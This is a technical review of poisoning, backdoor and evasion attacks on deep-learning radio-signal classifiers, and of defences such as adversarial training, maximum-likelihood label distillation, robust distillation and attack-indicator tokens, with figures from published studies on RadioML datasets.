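# Adversarial training and model validation against poisoning and backdoors in deep learning for radio signals

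## Radio-signal classifiers and how their training can be poisoned

A radio-signal classifier assigns a short recording of a radio signal to one of a fixed set of classes. The classes may be modulation schemes, which are ways of encoding information in a radio wave, or individual transmitting devices. Many recent classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn their decision rules by fitting their parameters to thousands of labelled example signals. Anyone who can alter those examples, or the training itself, can therefore alter the classifier's decisions.

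Such tampering is called poisoning. Some poisoning simply makes the classifier worse, while a backdoor (or Trojan) affects only signals that carry a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier assigns these signals to a target class that the attacker chose in advance, but still handles ordinary signals correctly. Researchers have tried two main families of defence on radio classifiers. Adversarial training trains the network on signals with small disturbances computed to mislead it as much as possible. Validation checks the training data and the network's internal activations, parameters and responses for signs of tampering.

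### I/Q samples and what classifiers do with them

A receiver measures an incoming signal against two reference waves at the carrier frequency, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. The match with the first wave gives the in-phase component I, and the match with the second gives the quadrature component Q. Each pair (I, Q) is called an I/Q sample, and it gives the signal's amplitude at that instant, √(I² + Q²), and its phase, the angle of the point (I, Q) seen from the origin. The usual input to the network is a recording of N samples, arranged as a table with two rows and N columns.

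Modulation classification identifies from such samples which scheme a transmitter used. In BPSK the transmitter switches between two phases, in QPSK among four and in 8PSK among eight, all at the same amplitude. QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. A radio that shares spectrum with others needs to identify the scheme to work out who else is transmitting, and an eavesdropper needs to identify it before demodulating an unknown signal.

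Engineers long classified radio signals using hand-designed statistics. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) instead gave raw I/Q samples to a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along its input. They compared it with classifiers built on 32 expert features. The network did better at low signal-to-noise ratios (SNR, signal power divided by noise power, usually given in decibels), where it matched the older methods on signals 2.5 to 5 dB weaker. Above about +5 dB SNR, the two approaches performed similarly.

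RF fingerprinting, also known as specific emitter identification, uses the same kind of input to recognise the device rather than the scheme. It works because no two transmitters are quite alike, even units of the same model made side by side. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of radio machine learning, traces the differences to manufacturing imperfections, such as a slight imbalance between the I and Q paths or an amplifier that is not perfectly linear. High-quality hardware has fewer of these imperfections, so military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint than cheap connected devices.

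### The RadioML 2016.10a dataset and its usual network

Much of the research on attacks and defences uses one public dataset, RadioML 2016.10a. It holds 220,000 signals of 128 I/Q samples each. The signals cover eleven modulations (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, QAM16, QAM64, CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4, WBFM, AM-SSB and AM-DSB) and twenty SNR levels, from −20 dB to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB, with 1,000 signals for each combination. The noise is a hundred times as powerful as the signal at −20 dB, while at 18 dB the signal is about sixty times as powerful as the noise.

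*Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) describes a dataset of signals simulated entirely in GNU Radio, a free signal-processing toolkit. The digital transmitters sent the works of Shakespeare, and the analogue ones sent a podcast episode. The simulated channel then added drifting clocks and carrier frequencies, fading, echoes and noise. O'Shea and West scaled each 128-sample window to unit energy so that a network could not use differences in signal strength that were artefacts of the simulation.

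VT-CNN2, the network commonly used with the dataset, has two convolutional layers, with 256 and 80 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 256 neurons and an output layer with one neuron per class. The first convolutional layer filters the I and Q rows separately, and the second combines them. O'Shea and colleagues reported 87.4% accuracy for this design across all SNRs, but on an earlier dataset. O'Shea and West note that they had not tuned it for 2016.10a. Perfect accuracy is probably out of reach. As O'Shea and colleagues point out, the eight phases of 8PSK include the four of QPSK, so a short stretch of 8PSK can look exactly like QPSK. Analogue voice signals are also ambiguous during silences, when only the carrier remains.

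The dataset is old by the standards of the field. DeepSig, the company that distributes it, now offers its datasets for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to make their own from real data. Researchers still use it, including in *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026). Using the same dataset makes studies easier to compare, but only roughly, because they split the data differently. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) trains on half of the signals and tests on the other half, while other work keeps only a fifth for testing.

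### Evasion, general poisoning and backdoors

An evasion attack changes the signal and leaves the model unchanged. Training searches for parameters θ that make the loss L(f(θ, x), y) small, where x is a signal, y is its true label and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) describes evasion as the inverse problem, in which the attacker holds θ fixed and searches for a slightly altered signal x* that makes the same loss large. The alteration has to stay small because a transmitter's intended receiver must still be able to decode the message, even as the signal fools an eavesdropper's classifier.

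Flowers and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have direct access to the classifier's input, transmitters that add a perturbation to their own signal, and separate devices that send one. With direct access, the attacker knows exactly what the network will receive. Over the air, noise and timing errors at the receiver also affect the perturbation, and Flowers and colleagues found that these effects can seriously hinder the attack. Without these effects, the networks perform badly under attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) concluded that they are "extremely susceptible", and Wong and colleagues cite two studies in which a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power was enough to evade a modulation classifier completely.

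Poisoning attacks a model during training. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) classifies poisoning as untargeted when it degrades the model's accuracy indiscriminately. For example, an attacker might assign false labels at random. In radio, an attacker can jam a transmitter while it senses the spectrum, so that it trains its classifier on misleading data. The resulting loss of accuracy shows up in an ordinary accuracy test.

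In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants an association between a trigger and a target class during training, then presents the trigger to the finished model. This second step resembles evasion, except that the attacker does not have to compute anything against the trained network, because the network has already learned the association. Some authors reserve "poisoning" for attacks that lower accuracy generally, whereas *Securing AI Systems* treats backdoors as a specialised form of targeted poisoning. The broader sense is more convenient because both kinds of attack can enter at the same points.

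*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested label flipping and backdoor attacks on conventional classifiers trained on small pictures of digits and clothing. Label flipping visibly degraded ordinary performance. The backdoors succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of triggered pictures, but clean accuracy on the digits changed by at most about 1.2 percentage points. The largest loss on the clothing pictures was 3.3 points, with a fifth of the training data poisoned. The figures do not carry over to radio because the models and data were simple, but radio experiments show the same pattern.

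### Where tampering can enter

Public datasets are the most obvious way to poison training. A single altered copy can affect everyone who trains on it, and the attacker need not know what network they will use. Collecting and labelling real radio signals takes many hours, which encourages people to reuse existing datasets. Wong and colleagues say that users who do not know how a dataset's signals originated should validate every signal before accepting it, but concede that this often takes too much computing and time. Crowdsourced datasets are also vulnerable because many strangers contribute to them.

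Outsourced training gives an attacker more control. A contractor who trains the network handles the signals, labels and parameters, and the customer may receive only the finished model. People who download a pre-trained model are in much the same position. They often train a small classifier on top of it for their own devices. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) shows that a backdoor in the pre-trained model can carry over into this classifier, which still performs normally on clean signals. The attacker used substitute data and did not need the victim's recordings. Checking the victim's own training set would not reveal the backdoor.

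An attacker could also poison a model through training that several devices share. In federated learning, for instance, each device trains on its own data and sends changes to the model's parameters to a server, which combines them. A dishonest participant could then influence a model that all the others use. Radio researchers have discussed the risk in more general terms. Wong and colleagues consider sensors that pass learned behaviour to one another, and warn that what a sensor passes on may misrepresent the real environment, by accident or because of an adversary. They suggest periodically saving the relevant parameters so that an earlier state can be restored.

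An attacker can also tamper with a signal before it is recorded. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, simulated an attack whose trigger is distortion from the transmitter's own power amplifier. They argue that editing a stored dataset is often impractical because security monitoring may detect the access and restore a clean copy. A distorted transmission enters through the antenna like any other. However, their attack still requires changing the dataset's labels for the distorted signals to the target class, and in their description the adversary also trains the backdoored model. An attacker who could only transmit would have to rely on the victim to mislabel the signals.

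### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary signals, with neither perturbation nor trigger, that a model classifies correctly. A backdoored model's clean accuracy is usefully compared with that of a model of the same design trained on untampered data. If the backdoored model is much less accurate, the difference exposes the attack.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered signals that the model assigns to the target class. For a set of n triggered signals x* and a target class t, it is

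ASR = (1/n) × (number of signals x* for which f(x*) = t).

The set should exclude signals whose true class is the target class t, because they would count as successes without any attack.

Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on signals that an evasion attack has perturbed. The figure means little without the name and strength of the attack. In radio work, strength is usually given as a power ratio, such as the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which is perturbation power divided by noise power. A good robust accuracy does not guarantee a good result on attack success rate, or the reverse, because robust accuracy is measured with perturbations that exploit the finished model's own weaknesses, while attack success rate is measured with a trigger pattern that the attacker fixed beforehand.

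### The phase-rotation experiment

In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) carried out what later authors describe as the first backdoor attack on radio-signal classification. The attack is also one of the simplest, which makes it a good example.

The experiment used the RadioML signals and a network with seven convolutional layers, which was deeper than VT-CNN2 and slightly more accurate without an attack. The task was to tell QAM16 from 8PSK. The attacker can change training data but knows nothing about the model. The attacker picks some QAM16 training signals at random, rotates each by a fixed angle and labels it 8PSK. The rotation turns every point (I, Q) about the origin, which shifts the signal's phase without changing its amplitude. The network then trains normally on the mixture of clean and altered signals.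 When the classifier is in use, the attacker transmits a QAM16 signal with the same rotation, and the attack succeeds if the receiver reports 8PSK. If a receiver admitted only signals with a permitted modulation, the rotation could let the attacker's signal through.

The experiments measured the accuracy of both an untampered classifier and the backdoored classifier on clean signals, as well as the backdoored classifier's attack success rate. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and results were averaged over 50 repetitions.

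Poisoning 100 signals was enough for an attack success rate above 90% at every SNR tested. The paper describes this as 10% of all samples, which fits a pool of 1,000, the number of signals in the dataset for one modulation at one SNR. Even with 400 poisoned signals, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of the untampered classifier. These two results come from different levels of poisoning, but 100 poisoned signals would presumably reduce clean accuracy less than 400 did.

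The result may not extend to problems with more classes. With only two classes, every QAM16 signal that the classifier gets wrong is labeled 8PSK, so ordinary mistakes in heavy noise count as attack successes. In an eleven-class problem, those mistakes would be spread across ten other classes. Still, guessing between two classes would give a success rate of about 50%, so noise alone does not explain a rate above 90%.

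The phase-rotation trigger depends on some regularity in the phases of the training data. Real receivers pick up signals with unknown phase because the oscillators in the transmitter and receiver run independently. If the phases in a dataset were already spread evenly around the circle, rotated signals would be statistically the same as unrotated ones, and the rotation could not serve as a general trigger. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report that the attack works over different channel conditions and that the attacker does not need to know the channel, but they tested it on simulated signals, and field recordings might have less regular phases. Later researchers have built quite different triggers, so the general threat does not depend on this one.

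### Why a clean test cannot reveal the backdoor

An untampered model and a backdoored one behave almost identically on signals without the trigger, so the two models score almost the same in a test on clean data. A larger clean test set does not help, because it only makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise. To see the difference, the tester would have to include triggered signals, which requires knowing the trigger or finding some way to search for it.

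A backdoored model can differ slightly from a legitimate one in clean accuracy; Salmi and Bogucka found theirs within about 2% of the legitimate model across the whole range of SNRs. They could make this comparison because they trained both models in simulation, but a user who receives a single model, or a single dataset of uncertain origin, has no untampered version to compare it with. There is also no agreed accuracy that the model should reach. Accuracy varies with the network, the SNR and how the data is split, and is below 100% even on strong signals, so a drop of one or two points would look like normal variation.

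The common practice of setting aside part of a dataset for testing can slightly raise the measured accuracy of a backdoored model. If the dataset was poisoned before the split, some altered signals end up in the test set with their false labels. The model assigns these signals to the target class, which matches the false labels, so its answers count as correct.

Inspecting the data is not much help either. In computer vision, the trigger might be a yellow sticker on a stop sign, which a person looking through the pictures can see even without guessing its purpose. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu argue that inspecting radio data this way is often infeasible. Noise and the channel already change each signal in fairly random ways, and a small phase shift is hard to distinguish from those changes. Radios also sample at very high rates, so there is a great deal of data to inspect.

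The false label is no easier to notice than the trigger. Anyone could spot a mislabelled stop sign, but few people could say whether a plot of 128 noisy samples shows QAM16 or 8PSK. O'Shea and colleagues plotted strong examples of all eleven modulations over time and by frequency, and observed that even an expert could not readily tell them all apart by eye. The rotation is also hard to detect with simple measurements. It leaves the amplitude of every sample unchanged, so it barely affects the SNR or the peak-to-average power ratio, which an engineer might check first. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, Huang, Liu and Wang (2023) designed poisoned I/Q sequences to be hard to detect, and report that traditional classification methods could not find them.

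## How adversarial training is done on radio signals

Researchers designed adversarial training as a defence against evasion attacks, and whether it also weakens a backdoor is a separate question.

### The objective

Ordinary training only has to make the loss small on the training signals as they are. Adversarial training searches for parameters θ that keep it small even when an opponent adds the worst permitted perturbation to every signal. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, who claim to be the first to defend modulation classifiers against evasion, write the objective as

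min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ].

The sum runs over N training signals, where xᵢ is a signal with true label yᵢ, δᵢ is its perturbation, and ε is the maximum perturbation size. The inner maximisation is an evasion attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the attacked signals. If ε is zero, the signals are unchanged and the expression reduces to ordinary training.

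The label yᵢ stays the same throughout, which is correct only if the perturbation is too small to turn one kind of signal into another. This is less obviously true for radio signals than for photographs, because some modulations differ only in how finely they divide the same range of amplitudes and phases.

Solving the inner maximisation exactly is impractical for a deep network, so training approximates it with the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each input value changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every I and Q value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and cutting the perturbation back whenever it grows too large. Maroto and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the method increases the loss. Tian, Zhang and colleagues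 (2024), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses for digital communication signals identification*, compared the two on RadioML signals at 12 dB SNR and found that 15 steps of PGD fooled the classifier significantly more often than FGSM at the same strength, so training with PGD exposes a network to more effective attacks.

### One training step

The program processes the dataset in batches of, for example, 256 recordings. For each recording, it starts with a perturbation that is either zero or random within the limit. It passes the perturbed recording through the network and computes the loss against the true label. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values, holding the parameters fixed, and moves the perturbation a short distance in the direction that increases the loss.

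This step may carry the perturbation past the limit. The permitted perturbations form a region around the original signal, usually called a ball, and projection moves the perturbation to the nearest point inside it. How it does so depends on how the limit measures size. Some studies limit the largest change to any single I or Q value (the ℓ∞ norm), in which case projection simply clips every change to the range from −ε to +ε. Others limit the square root of the sum of all the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm, written ‖δ‖₂). Projection then shrinks the whole perturbation and keeps its direction:

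δ becomes δ × ε / ‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ > ε.

If the limit is 0.095 and a step makes the perturbation 0.12 long, the program multiplies every value in the perturbation by about 0.79.

The program repeats the gradient step and the projection a set number of times, without changing the network, to produce the perturbed recordings. It then computes the loss on these recordings with their original labels, finds the gradient with respect to the network's parameters and updates them to reduce the loss. By the next time it trains on the same recordings, the parameters have changed and the old perturbations may no longer fool the network, so the program has to compute new ones. This makes adversarial training slower than ordinary training.

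The number and size of the steps vary. SafeAMC trains with seven steps, each 0.36 times the limit, and attacks the finished network with 20 steps of 0.125 times the limit. Testing with a finer search is good practice because a network might learn to resist a coarse search but still be vulnerable to a finer one. Tian and colleagues train with 15 steps and perturb only 60% of each batch, to preserve accuracy on clean signals, which adversarial training tends to lower.

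Adversarial perturbations are worth computing. Tian and colleagues also trained a network on signals with random Gaussian noise of similar size, which can be generated without gradients, and found that this improved robustness very little. Random noise rarely points in the few directions that mislead the network.

### Limiting a perturbation by its power

In image classification every pixel has the same fixed range, so a given ε means much the same thing for every picture. I/Q values have no fixed range, and their scale depends on the receiver's gain and on how the dataset's makers scaled the signals. The same ε can therefore be trivial on one dataset and overwhelming on another. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) wanted to keep an FGSM perturbation at least 10 dB weaker than the signal. They had to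 keep ε below 0.25 on a simulated dataset of Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, but below 0.002 on RadioML 2016.10a.

Power ratios avoid this problem. They also reflect a real attacker's limits, since a stronger perturbation takes more transmission power and is more likely to be discovered. Some studies use the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the perturbation, and others use the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR). In decibels the two add up to the SNR, so at an SNR of 10 dB a PNR of −10 dB is the same as an SPR of 20 dB.

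To run PGD, a researcher has to convert the chosen ratio into a value of ε for each recording. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, use

ε = √( PNR × ‖x‖₂² / (SNR + 1) ),

where both ratios are plain numbers rather than decibels. The derivation is short. A recording x contains signal of power S and noise of power N. The two are independent, so the total power is S + N, which equals N × (SNR + 1). The noise power is therefore the total power divided by SNR + 1. Multiplying by the PNR gives the permitted power of the perturbation. Power is an average over the values in the recording, so multiplying by the number of values turns the total power into ‖x‖₂² and the perturbation power into ε².

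Suppose the SNR is 10 dB, the PNR is −10 dB and ‖x‖₂ is 1. On a linear scale, the SNR is 10 and the PNR is 0.1, so ε is √(0.1/11), or about 0.095. The perturbation's share of the received power is ε², or just under 1%. Spread evenly over the 256 values of a RadioML recording, the perturbation would change each value by about 0.006, while a typical value is about 0.06.

The share of received power that a given PNR allows for the perturbation varies greatly with SNR. A PNR of −10 dB allows only 0.16% at an SNR of 18 dB, but 9% at an SNR of −10 dB, where most of the received power is noise. The formula also requires the SNR of every recording, which simulated datasets include as a label but a receiver in the field would have to estimate.

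### SafeAMC and the choice of strength

Maroto and colleagues first tried adversarial training on RadioML 2016.10a, using a version of VT-CNN2 and perturbations with an SPR of 20 dB. Without adversarial training, the attack made the network mistake signals for modulations with similar constellations (the sets of points in the I/Q plane that modulations use). It mistook BPSK for PAM4 and QAM16 for QAM64. Adversarial training made the network much more robust, but the network could no longer tell QAM16 from QAM64. Maroto and colleagues believe that a perturbation of this strength can turn one of these modulations into the other. The unchanged label would then be wrong, and training would penalize the network for correct answers. They suggest setting the perturbation limit separately for each modulation.

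They then moved to a harder dataset, RadioML 2018.01a, with 24 modulations and recordings of 1,024 samples. They trained VT-CNN2 and a ResNet, a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. The attacker had full knowledge of the finished network, and therefore of the defence, which consists entirely of the network's parameter values. The attacker's signal either went straight into the classifier's input or first passed through a simulated channel that added Gaussian noise at an SNR of 20 dB. The table gives the robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at an SPR of 20 dB.

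| Network | Training | Attack at the input | Attack through added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 | Ordinary | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| VT-CNN2 | Adversarial, SPR 20 dB | 25.1% | 26.8% |
| VT-CNN2 | Adversarial, SPR 15 dB | 27.8% | 28.8% |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 17.7% | 25.1% |
| ResNet | Adversarial, SPR 20 dB | 32.5% | 32.8% |
| ResNet | Adversarial, SPR 15 dB | 30.0% | 29.6% |

Random guessing among 24 modulations would give about 4%, so the attack left the ordinary VT-CNN2 almost unable to classify the signals. All the figures are low partly because the dataset includes very noisy recordings, down to −20 dB. The added channel noise clearly helped the ordinary ResNet, presumably by disrupting a finely tuned perturbation, but it made little difference to the adversarially trained networks.

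An SPR of 15 dB allows about three times as much perturbation power as 20 dB. Training at 15 dB instead of 20 dB made VT-CNN2 more robust but the ResNet less robust. Maroto and colleagues attribute the ResNet's drop to overfitting and recommend tuning the perturbation strength for each network.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler train several classifiers, each on perturbations of a different strength, instead of choosing a single strength. A separate network estimates the perturbation strength in an incoming signal, including whether there is an attack at all, and this estimate determines which classifier handles the signal. They report accuracy 30–50% better than with conventional adversarial training. However, the estimator is also a neural network, so an attacker who knew about it could try to mislead it too.

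### What a robust network responds to

SafeAMC also examined what adversarial training changes inside a classifier. Modulation classification, unusually, has a known ideal solution. If the channel is fully known, a maximum likelihood calculation gives the probability that each modulation produced the received signal. Under Gaussian noise, the most efficient way to make a signal look like BPSK to this ideal classifier is to move each received symbol towards the nearest BPSK point. If a network relies on the same evidence, a perturbation computed against it should move the symbols in the same way.

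Maroto and colleagues generated signals in 16 digital modulations at an SNR of 20 dB and trained one VT-CNN2 network normally and another adversarially. They then used FGSM to push signals towards BPSK. Against the ordinary network, perturbing a BPSK signal moved its symbols in seemingly random directions, although it made the network more confident. Against the robust network, it moved the symbols towards the line through the two BPSK points, but not along it towards the points themselves. They attribute this to the dataset, in which only BPSK and PAM4 have almost no quadrature component, so a small quadrature component is already strong evidence for BPSK.

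They also perturbed a QPSK signal towards BPSK. When the perturbation targeted the robust network, the symbols moved further towards the BPSK points, but the network still did not classify the signal as BPSK. A smaller movement made the ordinary network misclassify it. These plots support the idea that robust networks rely on the positions of symbols rather than on incidental patterns. However, they cover only two example signals and one network design, and they use a Gaussian channel, for which the ideal answer is easiest to define.

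### Labels from an ideal classifier

*Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2022) took this comparison further by using the ideal classifier to generate the training labels. An ordinary label gives the true modulation a probability of 1 and every other modulation 0, which is too certain when the signal is very noisy. The new labels give each modulation the probability that maximum likelihood assigns to it.

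In its standard form for Gaussian noise, and leaving out a constant factor common to all modulations, the likelihood of a modulation M is

Πₜ (1/|M|) Σⱼ exp( −|rₜ − sⱼ|² / 2σ² ),

where rₜ is the t-th received symbol, the sⱼ are the |M| points of the constellation and σ² is the noise variance. Each exponential measures how close the received symbol lies to one constellation point. If all modulations are equally common, dividing each likelihood by their total gives the probabilities.

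Suppose every received symbol lies almost exactly on one of the two BPSK points, and the QPSK constellation includes both. A BPSK transmitter uses each of these points half the time and a QPSK transmitter only a quarter of the time, so every symbol doubles the odds in favour of BPSK. After three symbols the odds are 8 to 1, and after ten they are 1,024 to 1. When the noise is strong, each symbol could have come from several points, so the odds grow much more slowly and the labels reflect real uncertainty.

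This calculation needs the noise level, the channel and the transmitter's filter, which a receiver in the field does not know. Maroto and colleagues generate their own training signals, so they know all three. They train the network to match the ideal probabilities and then use it without the calculation. In the adversarial version, they calculate the probabilities from the perturbed signal and treat the perturbation as slight extra Gaussian noise. The formula does not hold for fading channels, where the signal's strength varies and echoes overlap. For these channels, they first remove the fading, then compute a separate perturbation against the ideal classifier and use the resulting probabilities.

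Maroto and colleagues tested a ResNet on 20 modulations. Six of these, including the analogue ones, do not fit the formula and kept their ordinary labels. The attack was white-box PGD at the network's input, with seven steps and an SPR of 20 dB, the same as in training. On a Gaussian channel, adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 54.7% with ordinary labels and 59.4% with the new ones. They also tried keeping the ordinary labels and discarding every training signal that the ideal classifier assigned to a different modulation. This gave 58.4%, so most of the improvement in robustness may have come from avoiding misleading labels rather than from the finer probabilities.

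On fading channels, the new labels did not improve robust accuracy. It was 47.2% with ordinary labels and 46.9% with the new ones, a difference well within the variation between runs, though clean accuracy rose slightly. The method improved robustness only where the ideal classifier's assumptions held. The program added the attacker's perturbation to signals that had already arrived, so the perturbation did not have to pass through any of these channels.

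### Robust distillation for small devices

Small networks benefit less from adversarial training. The 2025 distillation paper, first published in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* in 2023, compares two adversarially trained transformers. A transformer cuts a recording into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence every other. The large transformer has 801,675 parameters, and the compact one may be the only one that fits on a battery-powered sensor. Against PGD at a PNR of −10 dB, the large one had a robust accuracy of 63.1% and the compact one 50.8%.

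Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". Earlier methods for transferring robustness match the teacher's final outputs. Zhang and colleagues also wanted the student to copy how the teacher relates the parts of a signal, which a transformer records in its attention map:

A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ).

Each row of Q (the queries) and K (the keys) is a list of d numbers that the network computes from one patch. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key, and the softmax turns every row of results into positive weights that add up to 1. The teacher and student cut the recording into the same patches, so their maps have the same size and can be compared directly.

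The teacher first goes through adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and perturbed signals. The student has 230,699 parameters and two layers, while the teacher has four layers. Each step of the student's training computes a three-step PGD perturbation and feeds the perturbed signal to both networks. The student's loss is the usual classification loss on that signal plus the distances between the two networks' attention maps. These distances compare the student's first layer with the teacher's layers one to three, and the student's second layer with the teacher's layers two to four.

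Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 RadioML test signals at an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker knew the student network completely and added the perturbation at its input. They changed the projection slightly so that every perturbation had length exactly ε, and therefore the stated PNR. At a PNR of −10 dB, the student's robust accuracy was 71.7% against the fast gradient method (FGM), a one-step attack, and about 63% against PGD. The accuracy against PGD was around 13 percentage points higher than that of a compact network after ordinary adversarial training, about 10 points higher than that of three of the methods that match outputs, and roughly equal to the teacher's.

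Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the student's loss changing more smoothly as the input changes. Averaged over 1,000 signals, the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input was 0.066 after normal training, 0.039 after adversarial training and 0.015 after distillation. However, small gradients also make it harder for gradient-based attacks to find perturbations that do exist. One sign of this would be that perturbations computed on another model work better than those computed on the student itself. Zhang and colleagues tested the student with perturbations computed on two substitute transformers. With PGD perturbations from the smaller substitute at a PNR of −10 dB, the student still classified 80.0% of signals correctly, well above its result against direct attacks. This makes it less likely that the student only seems robust because direct attacks failed to find effective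 perturbations, but does not rule it out.

A further test used RDL2021.12, a simulated dataset with fading and bursts of impulsive noise. At one perturbation strength, the student's robust accuracy was 19.0 points higher than with adversarial training under Rayleigh fading, which has no dominant direct path, and 9.6 points higher under Rician fading, which has one. The perturbations again did not pass through the simulated channels, although the signals did.

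### A transformer with an indicator token

The methods so far all try to classify perturbed signals correctly. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same group, adds a way to report an attack. A vision transformer normally processes a learned vector, the class token, alongside the patches. The class token gathers information from all the patches, and its output gives the modulation. This design adds a second learned vector, the adversarial indicator token, whose output classifies the signal as clean or perturbed.

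Training starts from a normally trained network and uses a loss with two parts. One measures how well the network identifies the modulation of both the clean signal and its perturbed copy. The other measures how well it tells the two apart. The total is

loss = 0.1 × modulation loss + 0.9 × detection loss,

which puts most of the weight on detection.

The training perturbations grow with SNR, so clear recordings receive larger perturbations than noisy ones. Holding the PNR constant would do the opposite for recordings of equal total power, because the perturbation would shrink along with the noise as the SNR rose. Increasing the perturbation with SNR seems reasonable, since a clear signal can withstand more disturbance before its modulation becomes ambiguous. However, Zhang and colleagues describe the increase only as incremental and do not compare it with a fixed size.

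A fair test must let the attacker target the detector as well as the classifier. The white-box attacks therefore follow the sum of two gradients, one that pushes the signal towards a wrong modulation and one that pushes it away from being labelled "perturbed". The tests used versions of FGM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated sign-based steps under an ℓ∞ limit. PGD and BIM stop only when the network both misclassifies the signal and fails to flag it. These attacks always give the two gradients equal weight, so an attacker who adjusted the balance for each signal might do better.

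Zhang and colleagues call a perturbation imperceptible if its PNR is at most 0 dB, meaning that it is no stronger than the noise. At 0 dB and an SNR of 10 dB, PGD defeated ordinary adversarial training almost every time, and the distilled transformer did no better. The good results at −10 dB therefore do not extend to the strongest perturbations this definition allows. The indicator-token network detected 68% of the attacks at 0 dB and failed on the other 32%. It had detected 80% at −10 dB, so the extra power helped the attacker evade the detector. With one-step FGM, the detection rate instead rose from 85% to 89%, perhaps because an attacker cannot do well at both fooling the classifier and evading the detector in a single step.

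Zhang and colleagues count an attack as defeated if the network either classifies the signal correctly or flags it, so these figures are not robust accuracies. A flagged signal's modulation remains unknown, but an eavesdropper would at least know not to waste effort decoding it and could try another method of classification. The overall accuracies combine 1,000 clean signals with 1,000 perturbed ones. By this measure, the network scored about 10 points higher than adversarial training under PGD at −10 dB, about 13 higher under FGM, and about 23 higher under BIM at one of the strengths tested.

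### Attacks that have to cross a channel

The attacks on all four designs went directly into the classifier's input, except in SafeAMC's tests with added noise. Tian and colleagues note that this kind of attack is very hard to carry out because the attacker needs access to the receiver's data. They still used it in their own measurements because it leaves out the effects of the channel.

Those effects can be large. In their 2024 study of stealthy attacks, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler delayed FGSM perturbations relative to the RadioML signals they were computed for. Once a weak perturbation was misaligned by more than about ten samples, it did little more harm than random noise of the same power. A separate transmitter can hardly control its timing that precisely, so for this kind of attacker a test at the input probably understates how well a defended network would perform. This does not hold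 for every attack, because a universal perturbation, which uses one fixed pattern for all signals, can remain effective when it arrives late, and other attacks account for the channel in advance. None of the four designs faced either kind of attack.

Tian and colleagues built a laboratory system with real radios. One radio sent signals with adversarial perturbations, another classified their modulation and a third checked that the message was still readable. The system used phase modulation with two, four and eight phases, and could run over the air or through a cable. The attack sharply reduced the original classifier's accuracy. A defended classifier did significantly better under attack and performed almost the same as the original without one. Tian and colleagues describe these results from the system's live display and do not give the accuracies.

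## What adversarial training costs in accuracy and computing time

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary signals. Tian and colleagues saw almost no loss on their laboratory system, which distinguished only three kinds of phase modulation. In simulations with 20 or more modulations, however, some networks have lost at least 25 percentage points of accuracy. Training also takes longer, and the resulting robustness may not extend to attacks or channels absent from training.

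### Why robustness can lower clean accuracy

Adversarial training pushes the network to give the same answer for every signal in a ball of radius ε, the largest permitted perturbation, around each training signal. This works only if the balls around signals of different classes do not overlap. If a QAM16 recording and a QAM64 recording are less than 2ε apart, some signals lie in both balls and would need both labels. The network then has to misclassify part of one ball or stop distinguishing the two classes.

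Little separates QAM16 from QAM64. Both schemes arrange their points in a square grid, with four points along each side for QAM16 and eight for QAM64. If both have the same average power and there is no noise, moving every QAM64 symbol to the nearest QAM16 point takes a perturbation with 4.8% of the signal's power. Moving each symbol halfway leaves it equally close to both constellations and takes a quarter as much power, or 1.2%, because power grows with the square of distance. An SPR of 20 dB allows 1%, and an SPR of 15 dB allows 3.2%. Moving QPSK halfway to BPSK takes about 15%. The same limit can therefore almost erase the difference between one pair of modulations and be harmless for another.

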